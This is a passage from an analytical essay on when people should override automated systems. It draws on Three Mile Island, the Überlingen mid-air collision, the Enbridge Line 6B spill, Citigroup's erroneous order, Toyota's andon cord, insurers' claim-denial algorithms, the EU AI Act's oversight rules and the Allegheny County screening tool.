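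Other readings conflicted with the level. The pressure was falling while the temperature stayed constant, which the operators should have recognized as a sign of a leak, but no display combined the two figures to show that the water was turning to steam. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F (141°C), and one emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign of an open valve. But a slight leak had kept that pipe close to 200°F for some time before the accident, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, attributed the extra heat to the valve's brief opening. Water collected in the containment building, and after 5 a.m. the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators switched the pumps off to protect them.

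More than 100 alarms sounded within minutes. According to the Kemeny Commission, operator Craig Faust recalled wanting to throw the alarm panel away because it gave him no useful information. Each sign of a leak had its own harmless explanation, and the operators were too busy to notice how many of these explanations they were relying on.

The first evidence of damaged fuel came only around 6 a.m., so for well over an hour they could probably have saved the core by restoring the flow. Someone stopped the leak at 6:22 by closing a backup valve, but almost another hour passed before anyone turned the emergency pumps back up, and then only for 18 minutes. The core was probably not fully under water again until about 10:30. Little radiation reached the public, but the commission estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the plant could be repaired.

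Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the operators. Some inquiries called operator error the fundamental cause. The Kemeny Commission accepted that the operators had turned a minor incident into a serious one, but it also blamed their training, the control room and written procedures that they could read as instructions to do what they did. Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* puts even more weight on the training, which explains why Frederick wanted to cut the flow. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the commission, stressed instead that the safety equipment had worked and that too little attention had gone to the operators' ability to override it. Because they had that ability, nothing prevented Frederick from cutting the flow.

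The industry had seen the same mistake before. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The level rose, the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency pumps. The mistake did no serious harm because the reactor was at 9% power and the operators closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to give operators clear instructions, but the company sent none.

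### Two instructions over Lake Constance

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects other aircraft through their transponders. It first warns the crew of nearby traffic. If a collision looks likely, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend, and the method depends on both crews obeying.

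On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. The Zurich controller responsible for both was working alone, because managers had for years tolerated one controller resting when traffic was light. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus from a second workstation. Technicians had put his radar into a reduced mode, and he did not know that this removed the visual warning of conflicts. They had also switched off the main telephone system. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not get through to Zurich.

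The official German report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructs what followed. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller, who had noticed the conflict late, told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, just as their descent began, their TCAS called "climb, climb" and the Boeing's called "descend, descend". The Boeing's captain obeyed within about two seconds. In the Tupolev, a co-pilot who had no duties on that flight pointed out that the system was calling for a climb. The instructor, who was in command, answered, "He is guiding us down." The controller repeated his order and told the crew about traffic to their right, though the Boeing was to their left. TCAS then called for a steeper climb, and the co-pilot spoke up again. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing everyone on both.

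The instructor's decision to follow the controller over TCAS seemed right given what he knew at the time. The crew had been watching the other aircraft on their display for more than a minute and a half when the controller urgently ordered them to descend to avoid it. They were already descending when TCAS issued an instruction to climb. The BFU thinks they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. They had taken a course on the system but had never practised with it in a simulator.

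The crew's manual was inconsistent about whether to follow TCAS or air traffic control. One passage prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS instruction, but another described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an aid for crews who had lost contact with controllers. International rules left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The co-pilot was right about TCAS, but he was junior and could offer only his opinion. Nobody in the cockpit said that TCAS took priority. If there had been a clear rule, the co-pilot could have cited it.

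The BFU found that the controller's order would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed below it. The planes would also have avoided each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The danger arose because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, and neither the Tupolev's crew nor the controller knew this was happening. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller, who believed he had already solved the problem, missed the message because the Airbus was calling on another frequency.

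### The warning from Japan

The same combination nearly caused a deadlier collision seventeen months earlier, on 31 January 2001. A Japanese controller noticed that two Japan Airlines aircraft, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10, were about to meet. He told the 747 to descend just as its TCAS issued an instruction to climb. The DC-10's crew also descended, following their own TCAS instruction. The 747's captain could see the other aircraft, judged that descending would take him clear, and assumed that the controller had considered the whole situation.

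The crews saw the danger at the last moment and manoeuvred to avoid a collision. SKYbrary's *ACAS II Bulletin* (2022) puts the gap at about 130 feet (40 metres), while a news report by Fullbrook (2002) gives 10 metres. The two aircraft carried 677 people. The 747's sudden manoeuvre injured 100 people on board, nine of them seriously. Investigators calculated that if the 747's crew had obeyed TCAS, their aircraft would have been at about 37,800 feet when the two passed, some 2,100 feet higher than it was.

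The captain could see the other aircraft through the window, so he had information independent of the machine. But the investigators observed that at high speed and high altitude, people can hardly ever judge another aircraft's movement correctly until it is very close. Independent evidence can therefore be worse than the machine's. In the 1979 and 1980 nuclear alarms, by contrast, the officers' separate evidence came from radars and satellites built to detect missile attacks.

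The Japanese investigators asked for international rules that put TCAS above controllers, but the Überlingen collision had already happened by the time Fullbrook reported this. The rules changed after the two accidents, and pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would clearly endanger the aircraft. They must follow it even when they believe they can see the other aircraft, so the 747 captain's reason would no longer justify ignoring one. The rule still stands, as Aero Corner's *A Government Inspection Jet Crossed an ANA 767’s Approach Path at Haneda* noted after a near miss in Tokyo in 2026.

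### Seventeen hours on a Michigan pipeline

The Canadian company Enbridge controlled Line 6B, an oil pipeline through Michigan, from a control room in Edmonton, Alberta. At 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, as the operators were finishing a planned shutdown, the pipe burst in a wetland at Marshall. The control room received several alarms at once, according to the US pipeline regulator PHMSA (2012), but the staff did not start their procedures for a suspected leak.

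An alarm of this kind does not stop a pipeline by itself. The staff overruled it because they concluded that the low pressure came from column separation, a bubble that interrupts the oil in the line. This was plausible, since they had just been shutting the line down and pressure falls when pumping stops. A bubble and a burst pipe can look alike on a pressure display, but operators close a bubble by pumping in more oil, whereas with a burst pipe they need to turn off the pumps and shut the valves.

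The line stood idle for about ten hours, and a new shift came on duty. At around 4 a.m., the new staff started the pumps as scheduled. Michigan Public (2012) reports that the first restart lasted an hour and the second at least 45 minutes. Staff set aside an Enbridge rule that limited how long they could keep pumping while such a problem remained unsolved.

In *Marshall, Michigan* (2012), the US National Transportation Safety Board estimated the spill at 843,444 gallons (3.2 million litres) and attributed 81% of it, about 683,000 gallons, to the oil that Enbridge pumped during the two restarts. If the staff had left the line shut, roughly 160,000 gallons would have spilled, even if nobody had recognised the leak.

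Each restart was also a test of the staff's explanation. Suppose that 1 in 100 such alarms comes from a leak, that a leak always survives an hour of pumping, and that a bubble does so 5% of the time. These figures are invented. After one failed restart, the chance of a leak becomes

$$\frac{0.01 \times 1}{0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 17\%$$

After a second failure, if it is as informative as the first, the chance is about 80%. On these assumptions, a bubble was by far the most likely explanation in the evening but a poor one by the next morning. The staff instead treated the failure as a reason to keep pumping. A limit on pumping time is useful because it sets how much failure to tolerate, before anyone has become attached to an explanation.

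People outside the control room had better evidence. Residents of Marshall had repeatedly reported a strong smell of gas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NTSB report* (2012), though many did not know a pipeline ran nearby. Canada's regulator, the National Energy Board, records that Enbridge learned of the rupture from a call to its emergency line at 11:17 a.m., more than 17 hours after the pipe burst.

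The NTSB called the rupture an "organizational accident" and cited inadequate training of control centre staff, according to ISHN, a safety trade magazine. This finding is more useful than the comparison its chairwoman, Debbie Hersman, made between Enbridge's response and the Keystone Kops, the bungling policemen of silent films. Two successive shifts accepted the same explanation, which suggests that the problem went beyond the abilities of one shift. Although a change of shift can bring a fresh look at a problem, it can also pass on a conclusion without the doubts that came with it.

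### An order for $444 billion

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a collection of shares worth $58 million but made a mistake entering the order and created one more than 7,600 times as large, according to figures from the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator.

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
| Order the trader created | $444 billion |
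| Part that Citigroup's controls blocked | $255 billion |
| Part that went on to a selling algorithm | $189 billion |
| Shares actually sold | $1.4 billion |

The trading software responded with 711 alerts in a single pop-up. According to the Bank of England, whose regulatory arm also investigated, the trader could override 646 of these, called soft blocks, but not the other 65, called hard blocks. The pop-up showed only the first 18 lines unless the trader scrolled down, and the trader could override the soft blocks without reading them all. The trader did so, and $189 billion of the order went through.

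The box showed only 18 lines of the list of 711 warnings, so it looked much the same as it would have for a far shorter list. Traders who see such boxes often may also develop alert fatigue, like the doctors in San Francisco. The software listed hard and soft blocks together, which made it harder to see that some warnings were far more serious than others.

Citigroup lacked the most useful control, a hard block on the total value of an order. The Bank of England found that such a block would have stopped the whole $444 billion order. Nobody would have needed to judge individual shares.

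The selling algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, which gave the trader time to notice the mistake and cancel the order, according to Better Regulation. By then the algorithm had sold less than 1% of what it had received, but that was still about 24 times the intended sale. Knight Capital's staff had no such control when their router malfunctioned. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million.

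### How these vetoes differ from correct ones

A harmful veto can look the same as a correct one from the outside. Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed an alarm although his crew had found no fault in the computer. The pipeline staff in Edmonton did much the same, but their veto caused harm. Praising people for trusting their own judgement over a machine doesn't help unless there is a way to tell correct vetoes from harmful ones in advance.

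One difference is whether the evidence people relied on could distinguish a dangerous situation from a harmless one. The direct sensor data that American officers checked in 1980 would have shown a real attack but not a computer fault. The pressurizer level, however, was high both when the system had too much water and when the reactor was boiling dry, and low pressure in the pipeline was consistent with either a bubble or a leak. The operators had plenty of indications but based their decision on one that fit both explanations.

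Familiar explanations made these vetoes easier. The relief valve at Three Mile Island was already leaking, so a hot pipe was normal there. Such explanations become familiar because they are usually correct, and staff who treated every alarm as an emergency would get little else done. They become dangerous when people can stretch them to cover any new reading. Before overruling an alarm, an operator can ask what the instruments should show in the next ten minutes if the harmless explanation is true. At Enbridge, they should have shown the pressure recovering.

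The vetoes also differed in what happened if they were wrong. Dismissing a nuclear warning meant waiting, while Frederick's veto reduced the cooling of a hot reactor. The pipeline staff started pumps on a broken line, and the Citigroup trader sent an order to market. These three actions increased the harm if the machine was right, so they needed better evidence than a decision to wait did.

Pressure to keep things running also encouraged people to overrule the systems, though not equally in every case. Enbridge had scheduled a start-up, so keeping the line shut would have meant departing from the plan. The operators in Pennsylvania were trying to protect expensive equipment, which is also why they switched off the shaking coolant pumps. A trader's job is to get orders into the market. The Tupolev crew were under a different kind of pressure because they had to decide within seconds and could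 not do nothing.

Unclear precedence mattered most in the Lake Constance case, although the Tupolev's manual flatly prohibited what its crew did. A rule might have helped in the other cases, but the pipeline staff had one and set it aside. A written rule has little effect if another rule contradicts it or if people have learned that they can ignore it.

### When a machine's stop should be binding

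A stop is binding if the person at the controls cannot or must not override it, and bypassable if that person may choose to. Citigroup's hard blocks were binding because the person at the controls could not override them. Law and training require pilots to follow TCAS instructions, although they can still fly against them. The choice between binding and bypassable stops depends on how well people can tell good stops from bad ones.

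Let r be the share of the machine's stops that are right. When people may override, they override a fraction h of the right stops and a fraction c of the wrong ones. As before, L is the loss when a dangerous action goes ahead and B is the loss from blocking a sound one. Making the stop binding avoids the harmful vetoes but also prevents the correct ones, so it pays when

$$r\,h\,L > (1-r)\,c\,B$$

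Suppose only 1 stop in 10 is right, and people override 20% of the right stops and 90% of the wrong ones. Making the stop binding, so that nobody can override it, is then worthwhile only if a dangerous action does more than about 40 times as much harm as a needless halt. If people click without looking and override 90% of all stops, the threshold falls to 9 times. The case for a binding stop is therefore stronger when people override automatically than when they use good judgement. A $444 billion order from one trader is an easy case for a binding stop, because stopping it is almost certainly right and a needless halt requires only a phone call to resolve.

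We can't calculate these fractions from accident investigations, which leave out the overrides that went well. Records of judges and managers who override good advice come closer to giving a rate.

A binding rule has a further advantage when two parties must act together. TCAS gives each crew an instruction that is safe only if the other crew obeys theirs. A pilot who overrides it, even with good judgement, makes the other crew's instruction less safe without their knowing. The BFU accepted in principle that pilots should have the final say, but pointed out that a pilot has no better basis for the decision than TCAS has. A controller has a wider view, but the controller in Zurich did not know what TCAS had told the Boeing crew to do.

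The argument against binding stops is that machines fail too, often in situations their designers did not foresee. Lion Air flight 043 landed because its captain could switch off MCAS, and everyone on board would probably have died if a rule had prevented him from doing so. People who are never allowed to overrule a machine also have less reason to learn how it fails, and its designers can't learn from their overrides.

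People usually draw the line by how much time is available, as in the FAA's exception for users who have too little time to decide. TCAS meets that test, but the limit Citigroup lacked would not, because the trader had time to look. That limit would still have prevented a large loss with little disruption. The size of the possible loss and the harm from a false stop seem at least as important as the time available.

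A stop can also block one person while letting someone else release it. Enbridge could have locked its pumps after a failed restart until someone outside the control room had checked the line, which would have provided new evidence as well as a second opinion. A bank can let a trader's supervisor release an unusually large order. Both arrangements take time, and the second helps only if the supervisor checks the order itself rather than relying on the trader's assurance. Limits must also be high enough for ordinary work, or people will split orders to stay under them.

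Permanently barring operators at Three Mile Island from reducing the emergency flow would have been a mistake, because they need to reduce it once a reactor is safe. A lock that released the pumps only when pressure and temperature showed that the water was well below boiling would have allowed this and still stopped Frederick from cutting the flow when he did. The lock would have depended on accurate sensors, and a false reading could have kept the pumps running until the system was full. That might have damaged pipes or valves, which is less serious than damage to the core.

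An exception to any such rule is safe only if people can reliably tell when it applies. Pilots may disregard TCAS if obeying would clearly endanger the aircraft, for example by flying it into the ground, and warnings of terrain or a stall generally take priority over it. Other cockpit instruments can detect these dangers. An exception for pilots who can see the other aircraft would have excused the 747 captain in 2001, who was honestly mistaken.

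Requiring crews to obey also makes their safety depend more on the software. The TCAS version on the two Japanese aircraft could not reverse its instructions when one crew flew the wrong way, so the DC-10 crew, who obeyed, kept receiving instructions that took them towards the 747. The newer version in use over Lake Constance could reverse its instructions, but not when both aircraft were descending at nearly the same height. Engineers had restricted reversals because frequent changes of instruction would have undermined pilots' trust. The version now mandatory in Europe allows reversals in cases like the one over Japan, which gives a crew that obeys some protection from a crew that does not.

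## Workplaces that reward or discourage overriding

Most chances to overrule a machine come in ordinary jobs, where someone makes the same choice hundreds of times a month and a manager looks at the results. Investigators have studied the vetoes of pilots and missile crews second by second, but the evidence on authority and incentives in ordinary jobs comes mainly from factory studies, court files and internal documents that journalists obtained.

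### The cord above the line

A moving assembly line carries each car to the next worker even if the last job went badly, unless someone intervenes. Toyota hung a cord along its lines, known as the andon cord, which any worker who sees a problem may pull. The first pull lights a sign and sounds a tune to call over a team leader responsible for a handful of workers, while the line normally keeps moving. If the two of them fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation, usually within about a minute, the leader cancels the call. Otherwise, the line stops when the car reaches that point.

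This design reduces the average cost of a needless pull. Suppose a needless stop costs 1 and a defect that travels down the line costs 9. The veto threshold is then 10%, so a worker should pull only if the chance of a defect is higher than that. If team leaders clear nine calls in ten before the line halts, the average cost of a needless pull falls to 0.1 and the threshold to about 1%. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a worker at such a plant can reasonably pull even when a defect seems unlikely.

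How the people above the team leader respond also matters. In an interview summarised in Lean Blog's *How Toyota Leaders React to Mistakes* (2024), Jeffrey Liker, who has written widely on Toyota, discusses the different duties of team leaders, group leaders and senior managers after a mistake. A worker who pulls the cord will probably pull it again if they get help, but probably not if they get a lecture about lost output.

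The best-known evidence that managers make the difference comes from a General Motors plant in Fremont, California, which closed in 1982 and reopened in 1984 as NUMMI, a joint venture with Toyota. Shook (2010), who was there at the launch, describes the old plant as a "dysfunctional disaster" that became a model factory with the same workers. Absenteeism fell from 20% or more to a steady 2%, and quality went from GM's worst to its best within a year, according to the Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes Toyota's methods.

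Shook's *How to Change a Culture* (MIT Sloan Management Review) presents the stop-the-line system as the best example of how the plant changed. Managers expected workers to stop the line when they found a problem. Stopping the line is easier when it is a duty rather than just a right, because workers don't need an excuse to do it.

Even so, permission alone may not have been enough. *Joe and Tetsuro Toyoda* (2017), a post on the personal blog A Learning Day, retells a story about a Toyota executive who visited NUMMI a month after it opened and saw a worker struggling to fit a rear light. He asked the man to pull the cord. With the plant's managers watching, the worker twice answered that he could fix it. The story is second-hand and has probably been embellished, but someone from the old plant might understandably not want to be seen stopping the line.

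No one knows how much of NUMMI's improvement came from the cord, because Toyota changed the managers, the training and the production methods at the same time, and many of the workers had just spent two years without a plant. *Cultural Transformation at NUMMI*, a multi-year field study in MIT Sloan Management Review, credits a hybrid of American and Japanese practice, though its researchers say they did not set out to judge individual practices as good or bad. The comparison does rule out the explanation that the workers themselves had been the problem.

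Other carmakers copied the cord more easily than the habit of pulling it. Lean Blog (2007) quotes a report that workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs only twice a week, far less than at Toyota. The report attributes this to generations of mistrust between the shop floor and managers. Pulls were rare even though Ford had worked with former Toyota people for a couple of years before the plant opened and had trained team leaders to respond.

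A low count could also mean that Ford's workers had few problems to report. Counting the defects that inspectors found at the end of the line, and how many of them had been visible earlier, would help settle this. Lean Blog bases its case for mistrust on the industry's history and gives no such figures. Secrecy is a poor explanation for the failures, at least at GM, which was slow to adopt Toyota's system in its other plants. Shook was in the meetings where Toyota supposedly kept its best methods to itself, and the Lean Enterprise Institute quotes him as saying "nothing was held back".

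### Fifty denials in ten seconds

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had more formal authority than any factory worker. Insurance laws and regulations require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes these reviews using internal documents and interviews with former officials.

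Cigna's software, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares the code for a treatment with the diagnoses that Cigna accepts as reasons for it. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, a doctor can reject the claim in a batch with many others without opening the patient's file. Rucker and colleagues reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in a month. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, in the trade publication Becker's, repeats a former company doctor's estimate that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

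At 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's doctors would have spent 100 hours on 300,000 denials. Spending five minutes on each file would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 80 doctors working full time for the two months. A Patriot crew had a minute to decide because a missile might have been on its way. Cigna's doctors faced no comparable urgency, so the time they had was a business decision. If the reported figures are right, the doctors could refuse a denial in name only, because they couldn't notice errors in files they hadn't opened.

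Cigna rejects this account. It told ProPublica, which published the investigation, that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings. Cigna also says that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care; that it covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures; and that a doctor's office can resubmit a claim with an updated code. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* quotes a company statement that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". Software that matches codes by fixed rules is ordinarily called an algorithm, although it need not be AI.

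Cigna's better argument is that reading the file might add little if most mismatches are simple coding errors. The published figures measure how fast the doctors worked, not how many denials were wrong. But if reading the file adds nothing, the doctor's signature adds nothing either, and Cigna was using doctors only to satisfy a rule.

The courts have not settled the dispute over Cigna's use of algorithms to deny health claims. In March 2025 Dale Drozd, a federal judge in California, let claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed, according to Courthouse News's *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He dismissed the claims that Cigna had improperly denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He accepted that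 three of the six plaintiffs had no standing to claim that Cigna had used PxDx to deny their treatment (InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* names them).

By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs apply in late October to represent a wider class and that Cigna respond in January 2027. No ruling so far has decided whether the batch denials were lawful.

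### A margin of one per cent

Toyota's methods also reached health insurance, apparently without the cord that lets workers stop the assembly line. In 2020 UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, bought naviHealth. The company manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's insurance for older people. Patrick Conway, the executive who oversaw naviHealth, admired Toyota's production system, according to *Finalist*, a series by Ross and Herman (2023) for the health news site STAT.

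naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of six million earlier ones and estimates, among other things, how many days the patient will need in a nursing home. Care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, follow each patient and can approve a longer stay. Only a doctor, called a medical director, can deny one. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the numbers as about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors. On paper, then, thousands of qualified people could overrule the prediction.

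Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that naviHealth measured coordinators on whether their patients' total days stayed within 3% of the algorithm's estimate in 2022, and within less than 1% in 2023. One coordinator had 27 patients. If the software had predicted 17 days for each, as it did for one of them, the total would have been 459 days and a 1% margin would have been about four and a half days. A single patient who needed another week would have exceeded that margin unless others left early.

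The 2023 total also included short stays, so a patient who got worse and soon went from the nursing home back to hospital would have made the target easier to meet.

Former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. Managers asked staff who often departed from the prediction whether they needed retraining. A training document suggested a reply to nursing homes that thought a patient was not safe to leave: "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence. Either way, the question puts the burden of proof on whoever disagrees with the software.

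NaviHealth's medical directors were supposed to be a second check. In 2021 staff complained that one of them kept overturning their recommendations for more care. A supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager said the company was unaware of the complaint and that it trained its doctors to read all the documents.

UnitedHealth says it neither uses the tool to deny care nor rewards staff for doing so. It says the 1% figure is one measure among several and does not apply to individual patients. In its court memorandum, the company says medical directors apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict, but acknowledges that coordinators use the tool to help decide when to review whether a patient should stay. Both sides therefore agree that the prediction affects the timing of reviews, but they disagree about whether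 it affects the decisions.

One earlier case is hard to reconcile with the company's description. In 2019 a naviHealth medical director cited the predicted stay of 16.6 days in saying that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, no longer qualified for nursing home care. A federal judge later called the decision to stop paying "at best, speculative". However, Walter's insurer was not UnitedHealth, which did not yet own naviHealth.

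The lawsuit against UnitedHealth puts the algorithm's error rate at 90%, a figure that has been widely repeated. As Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, this is the alleged share of appealed denials that patients won, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals, 18 reversals and 9,980 denials that nobody reviewed again. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate is probably lower than 90%, but we can't tell from these figures how much lower.

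The other statistic comes from a US Senate staff report of October 2024. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the report found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures along with the software, so the increase can't be attributed to the algorithm alone.

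The lawsuit began in November 2023. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law preempted them, but left two based on contract. Those two depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written commitment that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The March 2026 order required the company to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on performance reviews, pay and discipline for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care. These documents should be better evidence about incentives than the memories of people who left on bad terms.

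The order left open whether the tool makes coverage decisions. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a class. Under the same schedule, the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Why agreeing is cheaper

Insurers save money when they deny a claim, so their employees face pressure both to cut costs and to agree with a machine. The case of Zillow, the American property website, helps separate these pressures because its software's mistakes cost the company itself money. Zillow used a pricing model to buy houses for resale. In November 2021, it announced that it would end this business and cut about 25% of its staff, and it reported a write-down of about $304 million on its homes for a single quarter. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that managers who wanted to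 buy more houses had limited how far the firm's pricing experts could correct the model.

Zillow blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. Both explanations can be true, and nobody knows how many bad purchases the experts would have prevented. They worked in the same overheated market and might have overpaid too. The case still suggests that a company can discourage corrections even when it will bear the loss, if its managers measure speed or volume.

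In all three companies, as former staff describe them, someone who disagreed with the software had more to do and more to explain than someone who agreed. Overriding also leaves a record with a name on it, while agreement looks as if nothing happened. Suppose an operator thinks the system is wrong with probability p. Overriding costs effort k, such as a form or a conversation with a supervisor, and brings blame b if the system was right. Agreeing brings the same blame if the system was wrong, but only if someone traces the error back to the operator, which happens with probability d. An operator who considers only these personal costs will override when

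$$p\,d\,b > k + (1-p)\,b \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{k+b}{b\,(1+d)}$$

If k = 1, b = 10 and someone always traces the error, the operator will override when the system is more than 55% likely to be wrong. If someone traces only one error in ten, the threshold reaches 100% and the operator never overrides.

If the employer stops blaming people for honest mistakes when they override, and checks enough accepted decisions to trace half of the errors, the operator overrides when p is greater than k/(db), which is 20%. Toyota goes further by giving the worker who pulls the cord help with the job.

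Public agencies can also discourage staff from overriding automated systems, even without a profit motive. The European Data Protection Supervisor's paper *TechDispatch #2/2025* describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups. Advisers could change the result, but some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia, staff were supposed to check the debt notices produced by Robodebt, an automated welfare scheme. But performance targets rewarded the number of notices they issued, and many employees passed them on without a proper review.

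Being right offers little protection from blame, as Petrov learned when investigators looked for someone to hold responsible. Overruling the machine can also be the easier choice, as it was at Enbridge, where an alarm conflicted with a start-up already scheduled.

There is a reasonable case for making people justify an override. Nursing homes long had a financial reason to keep patients as long as possible, and Ross and Herman acknowledge that some did so when the care was unnecessary. An insurer that never questioned an extension would pay for a lot of unnecessary care. But the case for requiring justification applies to denials too. naviHealth could have asked its staff to account for patients who went home on the predicted day and were back in hospital within a week, as well as for those who stayed too long.

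### What regulators ask for

The EDPS paper comes closest to addressing incentives. It disputes the common assumption that operators have real authority to decide, and argues that they can use such authority only if they do not fear consequences from their employer. The paper is advisory and states that it offers no legal interpretation. It also reports an experiment in which the European Commission's research centre tested 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. Removing the penalty for overriding would therefore not be enough for people who have already absorbed what their employer wants.

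Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will apply from December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. It requires that overseers be able to override the system and be made aware of automation bias. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions performance targets or protects a person who overrides a system that turns out to have been right.

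Article 14 does change the default for systems that identify people remotely from a face or another physical trait. Nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. A reviewer therefore has to make an effort to approve a match but can block it by doing nothing.

California's Senate Bill 1120, in effect since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the patient's own clinical history and the treating provider's recommendation. Medicare's regulators have told private plans that, from 2024, they must judge each patient's circumstances and may not rely on software that ignores them.

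A doctor who never opens the file can't meet California's standard, so a 1.2-second review would be hard to defend. The rule raises insurers' legal risk, and those that take the risk seriously may give their doctors more time. But little changes for the doctors unless someone checks how long they spend on each file or how often they disagree with the software. A reviewer could open every file for ten seconds, meet the same targets as before and leave a record that looks much better.

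US federal regulations for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, bar managed care plans from paying reviewers in ways that encourage them to deny medically necessary care. Because these regulations concern pay, it is less clear that they would cover a length-of-stay target that managers enforce through retraining and the threat of dismissal.

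## Records of many overrides

Courts, hospitals and welfare offices often log what their software recommended and what people then did. These logs include the ordinary days that accident investigations leave out, and anyone who suspects that a veto is nominal can start by counting how often people use it. The count doesn't show whether the overrides were right, because that requires knowing what the correct decisions would have been.

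Most of the tools in these studies are simple statistical scores or fixed rules, and some are ten years old. The results are evidence about the people who oversee machines, but they are weak evidence about what AI can do now.

### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its call workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home and whether someone will report the child again. It shows the higher of the two risks as a score from 1 to 20. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool marks the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

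A fault in the tool made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so it calculated some scores from incomplete histories. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen. Most of the errors were small, but some were large enough to change whether an investigation was mandatory. Showing workers wrong scores on purpose would have been unethical, so the fault created a rare natural experiment. The researchers analysed 11,802 reports, excluding those the law required the county to investigate anyway.

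| What the screen showed | Share that workers investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory investigation, all reports | 66% |
| Mandatory investigation, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

Among families with the same displayed score, workers investigated about twice as many of those whose scores were too low. If workers had simply followed the displayed score, the chance of an investigation would have been the same. Reports that should have triggered a mandatory investigation were about equally likely to be investigated whatever the screen showed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

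The workers had paid at least some attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. Among reports with a correct removal score of 18 or more, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

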